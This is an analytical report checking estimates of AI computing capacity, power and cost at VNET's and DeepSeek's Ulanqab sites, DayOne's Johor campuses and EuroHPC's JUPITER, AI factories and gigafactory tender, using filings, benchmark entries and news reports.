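The city's own statistics are a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate for Bayin. The Next Web reports that Ulanqab has 172,000 petaflops in operation but doesn't specify the number format. Epoch AI estimates that Bayin has 243,000 petaflops at 8 bits. Both figures can't be right if the city's total is also at 8 bits and includes Bayin. At 16 bits, Bayin would have about 122,000 petaflops, or 71% of the city's total. That is possible, but Huawei, Alibaba and others also have data centers in Ulanqab. Either the official total leaves some sites out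 or Bayin has fewer working chips than Epoch AI estimates.

VNET could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing how much capacity customers use in each building. A sharp image of moving fans would at least show that the cooling was on. Only VNET, ByteDance or a supplier could identify the tenant and the chips.

### The projection to 700 MW

Epoch AI projects that Bayin will reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. In its note on the projection, Epoch AI is less definite and expects the nine-building section to be fully operational by late 2027 or early 2028. The western buildings are taking about two years each from land clearing to operation, compared with one year for the eastern buildings.

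The projection requires another 479 MW. If all of it comes from the four western buildings (Buildings 6 to 9), they would average 120 MW each, compared with 55 MW for the four already counted. They may well be larger, but in the latest sharp image, from May 6, 2026, Epoch AI recorded a full set of chillers only at Building 9, which still lacked its roof. Epoch AI expected that building to open by the end of 2026. The "current" 221 MW is therefore based on how the campus looked in the spring, and a new image could raise it.

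Epoch AI's computing projection also assumes, in effect, that the new buildings will use 910Cs or equally efficient chips, because it gives them about 553 H100e per megawatt, almost the same as the old ones. If they used Huawei's newer 950 series, at the 274 H100e per megawatt projected for Horinger's next building, the expansion would add 131,000 H100e instead of 265,000, and the campus would reach about 254,000.

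### DeepSeek's reported site

DeepSeek has not announced a data center in Ulanqab, and the closest thing to a company document is a set of job advertisements. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek was hiring senior staff there, at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month, to manage a data center from initiation and construction through to operation. The advertisements show that DeepSeek was serious about having a data center in the city, but they give no capacity and don't rule out the use of a building that someone else owns.

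The 1 GW figure comes from a late July Bloomberg report, which cited people familiar with the project. Oladimeji (2026) summarizes the report as saying that partial operation is planned by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* relays the same report and notes that the cost and construction schedule were unclear.

A week later, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) gave a more cautious account. Its sources said that DeepSeek had held talks with the local authorities, but that the two sides had not committed to the project. Meanwhile, they said, the company was leasing a limited amount of equipment from local providers. China Daily is state-run and its sources are as anonymous as Bloomberg's, so neither account is enough to refute the other. Both may be true, since a company can plan a site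 before it has an agreement.

By September, Bloomberg's sources had moved from the site to the chips, the 160,000 or more Ascend 950DTs mentioned earlier. The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) describes the site as one that DeepSeek "is building" and relays that the installation date depends on Huawei's production capacity. At 1.8 kW each, the chips would need about

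160,000 × 1.8 kW ≈ 290 MW,

less than a third of the reported gigawatt. This agrees with TechNode, whose summary says the chips would account for only part of the site's eventual capacity. Filling 1 GW of IT power would take around 560,000 chips, more than a third of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. It is also unclear whether the gigawatt is IT power. TechNode refers to "power consumption", which suggests facility power, while Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) has "1 gigawatt worth of compute".

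DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips to run its models and has no current plans to train on them, so their memory bandwidth may matter more than their H100e.

Headlines about DeepSeek have been more careful than those about Envision, and most use the word "plans". DeepSeek's order for Huawei chips is still uncertain. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that nobody has disclosed the delivery schedule or whether DeepSeek has signed a contract. A signed contract would confirm the order, and a statement from Huawei about delivery would be stronger evidence.

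The site cannot yet be checked with satellite images because Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab* lists its exact location as not public. A land or energy approval that named the company and the plot would reveal the location. VNET's eastern buildings each took about a year from clearing to operation. At that pace, satellite images should show cleared land by about the end of 2026 if DeepSeek is to open part of its site by the end of 2027.

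## DayOne's campuses in Johor, Malaysia

DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, has 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026). That is about twice the power of VNET's campus in Ulanqab and almost five times the computing speed. Epoch AI guessed that ByteDance was the tenant at VNET's campus, but it lists the chip owner at DayOne Nusajaya as unknown.

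DayOne is a colocation operator based in Singapore. It was the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS until it became independent in January 2025. It has two campuses in Johor, one at Nusajaya Tech Park and a newer one at Kempas Tech Park.

### Why Johor grew

Singapore is Southeast Asia's main hub for internet cables and cloud services, but it has little spare land or power. Its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since rationed capacity through competitive applications. DayOne won a share in the pilot round, according to *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center*, a release on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board. The resulting building has only 20 MW of capacity, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*.

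Johor is just across the border from Singapore, and DayOne's *Our Markets* advertises Johor's land, power-ready sites and direct connections to Singapore. The first three buildings at Nusajaya have three and a half times the capacity of the Singapore site. Being close to Singapore matters more for video and online shopping than for chatbots.

### Landlord, chip owner and user

DayOne leases space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and its customers install and run their own servers. Contracts usually last 10 to 15 years and are "take-or-pay", meaning customers pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026).

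A DayOne customer may be a cloud company that rents its chips to an AI developer. DayOne can therefore report its power capacity accurately without disclosing, or even knowing, how many AI chips its buildings contain. It generally charges customers for the electricity they consume, so its meter readings would show how heavily each building is used.

### Nusajaya, building by building

Epoch AI counts ten buildings, which it added in three groups:

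| Buildings | Counted as operational | Main basis for the date | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | December 31, 2024 | DayOne's figure for Johor | 50 | 34,000 |
| 3–6 | January 22, 2026 | The buildings looked complete | 190 | 248,000 |
| 7–10 | October 2, 2026 | An assumed delay of six months | 233 | 302,000 |

The figure for Buildings 1 and 2 comes from DayOne, which reported 120 MW in operation in Johor. Epoch AI attributes 50 MW of this to the two buildings. It probably subtracted the three older buildings on the campus, known as Phase 1, for which DayOne gives 69.5 MW of IT power:

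120 − 69.5 = 50.5 MW.

If so, the 120 MW is IT power too. The date is when DayOne's webpage was first archived, so the buildings may have opened earlier.

Epoch AI counted Buildings 3 to 6 because they looked finished. DayOne's website, which is a partial check on that count, listed 390 MW "in service" across both Johor campuses as of January 30, 2026. Epoch AI's 240 MW for Buildings 1 to 6 and the 69.5 MW for Phase 1 add up to about 310 MW, which fits within DayOne's total.

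Some of the capacity may have opened well before January 2026. Baxtel's directory listing, *DayOne*, shows one building, NTP-F, as entering service in the second quarter of 2025, while Epoch AI's timeline has no openings between December 2024 and January 2026. Baxtel also counts 16 buildings on the campus, but Epoch AI's ten and the three in Phase 1 add up to only 13. If the other three are real additions, Epoch AI's projection of no growth beyond 473 MW may be too low.

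### Four buildings counted without a new image

The latest high-resolution satellite image of Nusajaya is from March 27, 2026. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* also has a status report for April 5, possibly based on drone images, which the entry lists among its sources. On that date, Buildings 7 to 10 looked mostly complete, with some work continuing at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish construction and another three to reach full capacity. October 2, the day Epoch AI last updated the entry, is exactly 180 days after April 5.

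Without these four buildings, the site would have

473 − 233 = 240 MW and 584,000 − 302,000 = 282,000 H100e.

The assumed delay therefore accounts for about half of the site's listed capacity. At 240 MW, Nusajaya would have 9% more power than VNET's campus, which is well within the usual margin of error.

DayOne's stock market filing makes the larger figure more plausible. The company filed publicly for a US listing on October 5, according to Reuters' *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO* (2026). In the filing, DayOne reported 962 MW of capacity in service on September 20, up from 675 MW in June, according to ServerNews' *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха более чем вдвое* (2026). It added those 287 MW over the summer, when Epoch AI expected builders to finish Buildings 7 to 10. US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in such a filing, so these totals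 are better evidence than a figure on a website.

But the filing's totals cover every country where DayOne operates, so some of the 287 MW may be at Kempas or in Finland, where DayOne has developed two campuses with a combined 281 MW. Capacity can also be "in service" before a customer has filled the halls with servers. Builders have probably finished at least some of the four buildings, but there is much less evidence that all four were running at full capacity by October.

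### Phase 1 and Kempas

Epoch AI leaves out Phase 1 because Phase 2 was reportedly the first development in the region to support large-scale AI computing. Phase 1 opened on August 10, 2023, according to Data Center Map. Including Phase 1 would raise Nusajaya's power by 15%, to about 543 MW.

Excluding Phase 1 at Nusajaya is reasonable for a count of AI capacity, but the evidence is weaker than for the zone excluded at Horinger, which had visibly less cooling equipment. The exclusion is based on a report about what Phase 2 can support, which does not establish what customers installed in either phase. The estimate is too low if customers have since installed AI servers in Phase 1, and too high, potentially by a larger amount, if much of Phase 2 contains ordinary servers.

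For Kempas, the only available estimate comes from subtraction:

390 − 240 − 69.5 ≈ 80 MW in January 2026.

The Kempas estimate is weak because any error in the Nusajaya estimate changes it by the same amount. If Nusajaya's Buildings 1 to 6 had 264 MW, 10% more than Epoch AI estimated, Kempas would have had only about 56 MW.

The plans for Johor also seem to have grown. In July 2025, DayOne's general manager in Malaysia gave a target of up to 500 MW for the two campuses combined, according to The Star's *Malaysia to be focus of DayOne's plans* (2025). Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya, added to Phase 1, exceeds that target. Either DayOne expanded its plans, as its later financing suggests, or the estimate is somewhat high.

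### The B300 assumption

Epoch AI assumes that Nusajaya uses Nvidia's H100 and B300 chips. The first two buildings have 680 H100e per megawatt, which fits H100s. The other eight have

550,000 / 423 ≈ 1,300 H100e per megawatt,

which fits B300s. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, they would hold some 220,000 B300s.

Inferring chips from what was available at the time works better when the owner is known. When the tenant is unknown, it is only a guess that they use the newest Nvidia chip. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions, with power held at 473 MW.

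| Contents of Buildings 3–10 | H100e for the whole site |
|---|---|
| B300s throughout, as Epoch AI assumes | 584,000 |
| H100s, at the same ratio as Buildings 1–2 | 322,000 |
| B300s in half the capacity, ordinary servers in the rest | 309,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs, at the ratio Epoch AI uses for VNET | 270,000 |
| No AI chips | 34,000 |

The last case is unlikely, but the middle three are plausible, and each would cut the computing estimate by about half. If Baxtel is right about NTP-F, at least one building also entered service before Nvidia was shipping B300s in large numbers.

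### Reported tenants

In the filing, DayOne describes its largest customer, without naming it, as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. The Information, a technology news site, identified the customer as ByteDance. The customer provided 69.2% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and 87.0% of its revenue came from Malaysia, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026).

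These two percentages set a minimum for the customer's share in Malaysia. All other customers together provided 30.8% of total revenue. Even if every dollar of that came from Malaysia, the largest customer would still have provided

87.0 − 30.8 = 56.2% of total revenue there,

or 65% of the Malaysian revenue. The maximum is 69.2 / 87.0 ≈ 80%. Revenue is only a rough guide to megawatts, and it includes Phase 1 and Kempas. Still, if The Information is right, ByteDance was almost certainly the main tenant in Johor before Buildings 7 to 10 opened.

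By September, ByteDance had committed to lease 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. DayOne describes its 281 MW in Finland as fully booked, and 金融界 links that capacity to TikTok's data centers there. If ByteDance leased all 281 MW, the other 557 MW would be in Malaysia and Thailand.

The Information reported that ByteDance would use the 838 MW for video services and e-commerce transactions, according to 智东西. This doesn't rule out AI chips, because recommending videos can require many GPUs. But storing and streaming video mostly requires ordinary servers. If ByteDance's halls contain both kinds of hardware, the third row of the table may be more accurate than the first.

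Oracle is reportedly DayOne's second-largest customer, providing 15.1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Oracle could have provided at most 17% of the Malaysian revenue, so it is unlikely to fill most of Nusajaya's older buildings. The newer buildings may have different tenants. ByteDance reportedly accounts for less than half of DayOne's contracts for 2027, and DayOne has been adding customers.

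ByteDance has other landlords in Johor. The Chinese news site Bianews, in *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), describes it as the main tenant of Bridge Data Centres there. ByteDance's capacity in the state therefore overlaps only partly with DayOne's, and neither can be used to measure the other.

### What US export rules allow

US export rules provide some evidence about the chips. Since late 2023, the Commerce Department has required a license to ship Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if they are delivered to another country. Shipping B300s to ByteDance in Johor would therefore require a license.

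In 2025, the rules depended more on who owned the chips than on who used them. An American or Malaysian cloud company could generally install such chips in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance. The main exceptions were for uses such as military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance used such an arrangement in Norway, gaining access to Nvidia B200s through the British company Nscale. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) gives the number as 2,304. That is about 1% of the number of chips that Epoch AI's estimate implies for Buildings 3 to 10 at Nusajaya. Nscale's filing for a stock market listing did not name ByteDance either.

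DayOne's customers normally supply their own servers. If ByteDance does so in Johor, its halls probably contain older or less powerful chips, Chinese chips or ordinary servers, unless it has a US license. B300s would be easier to explain if a non-Chinese company owned them and rented them to ByteDance, or if the tenant were another company, such as Oracle. Epoch AI's computing estimate depends on one of these explanations being true for most of the site. Customs records or a cloud company's asset list could show which explanation is correct.

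### Contracted, billed and used power

DayOne and its lenders have published many other figures. Most of them count something other than the capacity of the Johor campuses.

| Figure | Where and when | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 390 MW | Johor, January 2026 | Capacity in service |
| 962 MW | All markets, September 2026 | Capacity in service |
| Over 1 GW | All markets, October 2026 | Capacity that DayOne bills for |
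| 2.3 GW | All markets, October 2026 | Capacity customers have contracted |
| 1.1 GW | All markets, October 2026 | Further capacity customers have reserved |
| 4.6 GW | All markets, October 2026 | DayOne's "total resources" |
| Over 1 GW | Malaysia, June 2026 | Contracted renewable energy |

The October figures come from a company release, which the Chinese property and infrastructure site 睿思网 summarized in *DayOne将马来西亚融资额度提升至72亿美元，已计费容量突破1GW* (2026). The billed capacity is the closest to actual use, but under take-or-pay contracts a customer may be paying for empty racks. The 2.3 GW under contract nearly equals the 962 MW in service plus the 1,328 MW under construction. A contract is therefore good evidence that DayOne intends to build, but more than half of the contracted capacity had not yet been built.

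In the headline of its release, DayOne (2026) announced that it had increased its loan financing in Malaysia to $7.2 billion, that "total billings" had passed 1 GW and that bookings had reached 2.3 GW. The billings and bookings are global totals, but a reader could easily take them as figures for Malaysia.

The loan is for Johor. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that seven banks added 15 billion ringgit to an equal amount from 2025. The total, about $7.2 billion, is not comparable to Epoch AI's cost estimate of $17.9 billion for Nusajaya, because that estimate includes servers that the tenants buy. At Epoch AI's rate of $12 million per megawatt for construction, land and utility works, the loan would pay for about 600 MW. That is a plausible size for the Johor program, but banks may release the money in stages, and DayOne also has billions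 of dollars from shareholders.

The renewable energy figure comes from DayOne's agreements with TNB, Malaysia's main electricity utility. In June 2025, DayOne signed up for 500 MW of renewable energy over 21 years. It later added agreements for about 1.5 GW of peak solar capacity and 2.2 GWh of batteries. Solar panels in Malaysia average roughly a sixth of their peak output, so the newer agreements would supply about 250 MW on average. The agreements cover generating capacity that TNB's subsidiaries will provide, which is separate from the size of the campuses' grid connections and the electricity the campuses use.

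DayOne's chief executive also called the company TNB's largest customer. This is consistent with several hundred megawatts of demand in Johor, but she gave no consumption figure.

Government approvals are an even weaker indicator of actual use, because a developer may never build an approved project or may take years to fill it. TNB's 2025 investor briefings listed signed supply agreements, completed grid connections and actual load separately. Data centers' actual load was well under half of the capacity TNB had connected. TNB's readings for Nusajaya would show whether the site draws close to the 473 MW in Epoch AI's entry, but not how much of the electricity goes to AI chips.

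## EuroHPC: JUPITER, AI factories and AI gigafactories

A public body buys Europe's public supercomputers and publishes the contracts, so these machines are much easier to check than DayOne's data centers in Johor, where outsiders can't count the chips that customers have installed.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a legal and funding body that the EU created in 2018 to buy supercomputers jointly with participating countries. A national computing center usually houses and runs each machine, and researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe can apply for time on it. The most powerful machine is JUPITER, at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research center in western Germany.

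EuroHPC JU also runs two AI programs with similar names. An AI factory is a public supercomputer with extra services for companies that want to use AI. An AI gigafactory would be a mostly privately financed facility with at least 75,000 advanced chips. EuroHPC JU is setting up 19 AI factories, but no gigafactory exists yet.

### What the contracts disclose

EuroHPC JU signed the €273 million contract for JUPITER on September 29, 2023, according to its award notice, *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of JUPITER Exascale Supercomputer* (2023). Two groups bid, and the contract went to Bull, which belonged to the French company Eviden, and ParTec, a Munich supercomputing company. The notice also lists the weights used to judge the bids: 50 for technical design, 50 for total cost of ownership, 16 for European added value and 12 for services.

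EuroHPC JU owns JUPITER and pays half the cost, according to *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (EuroHPC JU, 2023). Germany's federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each pay a quarter. EuroHPC JU and Germany allocate computing time in proportion to their investments, so each should control about half.

When the European Commission announced the agreement to host JUPITER at Jülich, it gave a maximum budget of €500 million. This is almost twice the value of the €273 million contract, which covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. The difference presumably covers electricity, staff and other running costs.

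Few private owners publish this much about a single site, but the award notice for JUPITER has no chip count or power figure, so those figures have to come from other records.

### 23,536 chips and 15.8 MW

JUPITER has two main modules. The Booster contains the Nvidia GPUs, and the smaller Cluster contains ordinary processors. The Cluster is designed to have more than 1,300 nodes (separate computers), each with two European-designed Rhea1 chips, according to The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer*. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which runs JUPITER, expected the Cluster to reach just over 5 petaflop/s at 64 bits, about 0.5% of what it expected from the Booster (*Current Status and Future Directions*, 2024). The figures below are for the Booster alone.

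JUPITER has 23,536 GH200 "superchips", in 5,884 nodes of four, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), a paper about an atmospheric model trained on the machine. Early announcements rounded the number to 24,000. Each superchip combines one CPU with one GPU of the same generation as the H100, so the number of GPUs is also 23,536.

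JUPITER's entry in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, supports this count. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists 4,801,344 "cores", a total that includes both the CPU cores and the GPUs' processing blocks. A GH200 has 72 CPU cores and 132 GPU blocks, 204 in all, and

4,801,344 / 204 = 23,536.

Both numbers probably come from Jülich or its suppliers, so comparing them is more a consistency check than independent proof. Users also can't always access every chip. The researchers who trained the atmospheric model had access to about 5,200 nodes, or 88% of the machine.

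TOP500 also lists a power consumption of 15,794 kW during the benchmark run, or about 0.67 kW per chip. This is a "Level 1" measurement, the least strict of three levels, and it lets an operator measure part of a machine and scale up the result. Nvidia had earlier given a figure of 18.2 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Europe's first exascale supercomputer will feature 24,000 Nvidia GH200 Superchips*.

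JUPITER is therefore a useful test of how Epoch AI converts chips into megawatts. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kW, and Epoch AI's default factor for the rest of the servers and other IT equipment is 1.74, so an analyst who knew only the number of chips would estimate

23,536 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 ≈ 28.7 MW.

That is 82% more than the measured power. Part of the gap arises because the formula estimates capacity, while TOP500 lists consumption during one run. JUPITER's chips also seem to run below their full speed, which reduces their power use. The theoretical peak in the TOP500 entry works out to 52 teraflop/s per chip at 64 bits, compared with Nvidia's rating of 67. A default that works for commercial sites could therefore be very inaccurate for a public machine designed to save energy.

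At Epoch AI's flat rate of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, 15.8 MW would cost about $410 million, but the contract, which included maintenance, was worth roughly $290 million at the time.

### From 1 to 93 exaflop/s

The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. JUPITER solved one with 22.5 million equations. Solving *n* equations takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, so the run needed

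2/3 × (2.254 × 10⁷)³ ≈ 7.6 × 10²¹ operations.

JUPITER scored 1,000 petaflop/s, or 1 exaflop/s, on Linpack. At that speed, the calculation takes a little over two hours. Linpack therefore measures sustained performance, whereas H100e is based on theoretical peaks.

The same chips have a much higher peak speed at 8 bits. At the H100's rate of 1.979 petaflop/s each, they reach

23,536 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.66 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

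or about 47 exaflop/s. Nvidia's data sheet speed, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros, doubles this to 93. The table lists the figures that have appeared for the machine, together with the 47 calculated here.

| Exaflop/s | Precision | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64 bits | Measured speed on Linpack |
| 1.2 | 64 bits | Theoretical peak in the TOP500 entry |
| 47 | 8 bits | Theoretical peak without skipping zeros |
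| Over 70 | 8 bits | Jülich's figure from September 2024 |
| 90 or more | 8 bits | Nvidia's and ParTec's figure, which assumes skipped zeros |

ParTec's *Tech know-how to go* gives the number of bits and describes the figure of over 90 exaflops as theoretical. Data Center Dynamics reports Nvidia's figure as 90 exaflops "for AI training", without a number format. The same article gives 16 petaflops for a node of four chips, or 4 petaflops per chip, which matches the data sheet speed with zeros skipped.

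Jülich's "over 70" is harder to explain because it is too high for the ordinary 8-bit peak and oddly low for the doubled one. The chips' reduced speed may be the reason. If they run at 52/67 of their rated speed at 8 bits too, the doubled figure falls from 93 to about 72.

heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer*, translated from German, gives JUPITER's speed as "exactly 1 trillion" operations per second, which is too low by a factor of a million. In German, *Trillion* means a billion billion, so the figure was presumably right in the original.

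### Fifth on a voluntary list

JUPITER entered the TOP500 in fourth place in June 2025, with 793 petaflop/s, and kept that place in November, when it reached 1 exaflop/s. It dropped to fifth in June 2026 with the same score, because a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflop/s. The top ten stayed the same that November, according to TOP500 (2026).

Owners submit results to the list voluntarily, and The Next Platform (2025) noted that many large machines were missing, including those of China's national laboratories. LineShine's debut shows that a machine can stay off the list until its owner decides to enter it. Large commercial AI sites are also mostly absent. JUPITER is therefore fifth only among machines whose owners submitted a 64-bit result. The other exascale machines on the list are LineShine and three at US government laboratories.

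A related ranking uses a version of Linpack that lets machines do much of the calculation at lower precision. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan placed fifth in that ranking in November 2025, with 3.3 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *El Capitan retains #1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system*. The same score in the main ranking would put it ahead of LineShine.

### JUPITER and Abilene

The GPU in a GH200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as an H100, so JUPITER has about 23,500 H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 1,019,000 H100e in late November 2026, or 43 times as much. A single building at Abilene has more than five times as much as JUPITER.

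Using the wrong exaflop figure would change this comparison completely. Abilene's 1,019,000 H100e equal about 2,017 exaflop/s at 8 bits without skipping zeros.

| JUPITER figure used | Abilene's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 exaflop/s (Linpack) | 2,017 times |
| 47 exaflop/s (8 bits) | 43 times |
| 93 exaflop/s (8 bits, zeros skipped) | 22 times |

Only the figures in the middle row are directly comparable, and they still favor the kind of work that Abilene does. JUPITER's users also run climate and materials simulations. Many of these need 64-bit arithmetic, which H100e does not measure.

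The power figures also aren't directly comparable, because JUPITER's is consumption measured during a benchmark and Abilene's is capacity. JUPITER has about 1,490 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,236 at Abilene, although Abilene's chips are a generation newer. These ratios can't establish which site is more efficient.

### What an AI factory contains

The EuroHPC JU release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas", which connect users elsewhere to a factory's computing and services. The factories give startups and small companies free, customized support. Some have a new supercomputer and others build on an existing one, so the number of factories is a poor guide to computing capacity.

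Jülich's AI factory is mainly a set of services built around JUPITER. heise online's *JUPITER* reports that EuroHPC JU, the federal government and two German states are investing €55 million in the factory. The plan includes a new module called JARVIS for running trained models. Jülich Supercomputing Centre's tender, *JARVIS Eine zentrale Plattform für KI Inferenz*, estimates the contract's value at €23.1 million over five years, less than a tenth of the JUPITER contract.

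The Italian and Swedish projects are buying new machines. EuroHPC JU's *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026) records a €290 million contract with the Italian company E4 and Dell for a machine at CINECA, Italy's main academic computing center. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of MIMER Supercomputer* (2026) records a contract of just under €30 million with Bull for the Swedish factory's machine. Each project counts as one AI factory, although the Italian contract is worth almost ten times as much as the Swedish one.

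Both 2026 notices are less informative than the one for JUPITER. They give the winners, the value, the signing date in April 2026 and the number of bids (five in each case), but refer readers to the procurement documents for the award criteria. Neither has a chip count or a power figure, and the official place of performance is "anywhere" in Italy for one and anywhere in the European Economic Area for the other. The contracts can't be converted into H100e until technical specifications or a TOP500 entry are available.

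A supercomputer can also take years to start working after the contract is signed. EuroHPC JU signed the contract for JUPITER in September 2023, and the machine reached its target speed in November 2025. The Dutch AI factory was still looking for a supplier for its supercomputer in May 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer* (2026).

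Even EuroHPC JU has not always distinguished contracted machines from deployed ones. Its July 2026 release on gigafactories describes 12 supercomputers as "already deployed", including Alice Recoque, a second exascale machine, in France. EuroHPC JU had signed the contract for that machine only the previous November, according to its *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). Four months after the July release, its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) described preparations for the machine's arrival in 2027.

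### From 77 proposals to a tender

The Commission presented the gigafactory plan in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a program meant to mobilize €20 billion for up to five sites. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, with possible sites in Germany, Italy, France, Poland and several other countries, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In September 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming". But the proposals did not commit anyone to building, so they are weak evidence of how many sites companies would finance.

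The Commission also signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, to help turn the proposals into projects that banks would fund. The agreement covers advice for the bidders and possible co-financing, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*.

EuroHPC JU's mandate did not cover gigafactories until early 2026, when the EU expanded it with Regulation 2026/150. The regulation allowed public bodies to support the sites in two ways, one of them a direct contribution, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The tender that followed relies on the EU and national governments buying computing time. Having them as early, reliable customers should make it easier for the consortium to borrow.

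EuroHPC JU opened the tender on July 30, 2026, for "up to seven" gigafactories, and may choose fewer than seven if too few good bids arrive. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) and Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) both omit "up to" from their headlines.

### How large a gigafactory would be

According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the tender is for four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI accelerators each and three large sites with at least 100,000 each. These minimums appear to be based on JUPITER, which has 23,536 chips. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories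 have, which would be about 71,000 to 94,000 if measured against JUPITER.

The round values used earlier for a recent Nvidia GPU, about 2.5 H100e and 2.09 kW of IT power per chip, give a rough idea of the size, though the bidders may choose different chips.

| | Minimum accelerators | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium gigafactory | 75,000 | 188,000 | 157 |
| Large gigafactory | 100,000 | 250,000 | 209 |
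| All seven | 600,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,254 |

A gigafactory would therefore need only about a fifth of a gigawatt at its minimum size. All seven together would have roughly as much power as Colossus 2 had in late November 2026. When the first gigafactory opens, probably in the second half of 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have nearly twice as much power as all seven, based on Epoch AI's projection.

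These are minimums, and chips bought in 2028 should be faster. EuroHPC JU says the funding is meant to support later expansion as well as the first installation. Still, the program as tendered would be small compared with the largest American campuses.

The rules let a consortium spread a single gigafactory over several locations, including in different countries. Epoch AI would probably count each location as a separate site in its dataset.

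### €30 billion, of which €1 billion is firm

The usual headline figure for the program is €30 billion. According to Open Future, a European think tank, the only firm EU commitment is around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Together that would be about €2 billion, or one fifteenth of the headline figure. Divided equally among seven sites, it would be about €286 million each, close to the €273 million that EuroHPC JU and Germany agreed to pay for JUPITER.

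Private investors would supply most of the rest. EuroHPC JU expects more than €20 billion from them and says that most of the public money will come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. This forecast covers only private investment and is a different figure from InvestAI's €20 billion, which was the amount to be mobilized for the original plan of up to five sites.

The Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site fits the headline, since seven sites would cost €28–35 billion. But it may be low, because Epoch AI's flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt gives $6.0 billion for a medium gigafactory and $7.9 billion for a large one. The estimates would agree only if a euro were worth about $1.50 or more. Epoch AI's rate was too high for JUPITER's servers, though, so it is not a reliable guide to European prices.

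### The tender in late 2026

EuroHPC JU originally set a bid deadline of November 12, 2026. In October it moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is probably only weak evidence of low interest, because the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline and companies preparing a bid worth billions have little reason to submit it early.

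On November 5, EuroHPC JU postponed the bid deadline for Lot 1, one of the tender's two parts, to February 4, 2027. The deadline for Lot 2 stayed at December 3. Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) reported only the move to February. EuroHPC JU also told bidders that, for technical reasons, it would disregard everything already in the system, so anyone who had already bid had to resubmit.

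Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, blamed bureaucracy for delaying the Czech project. EuroHPC JU says the February date gives member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. This is plausible, since the program depends on matching funds from national governments, but it also means that some of the public money was not yet in place three months after the tender opened.

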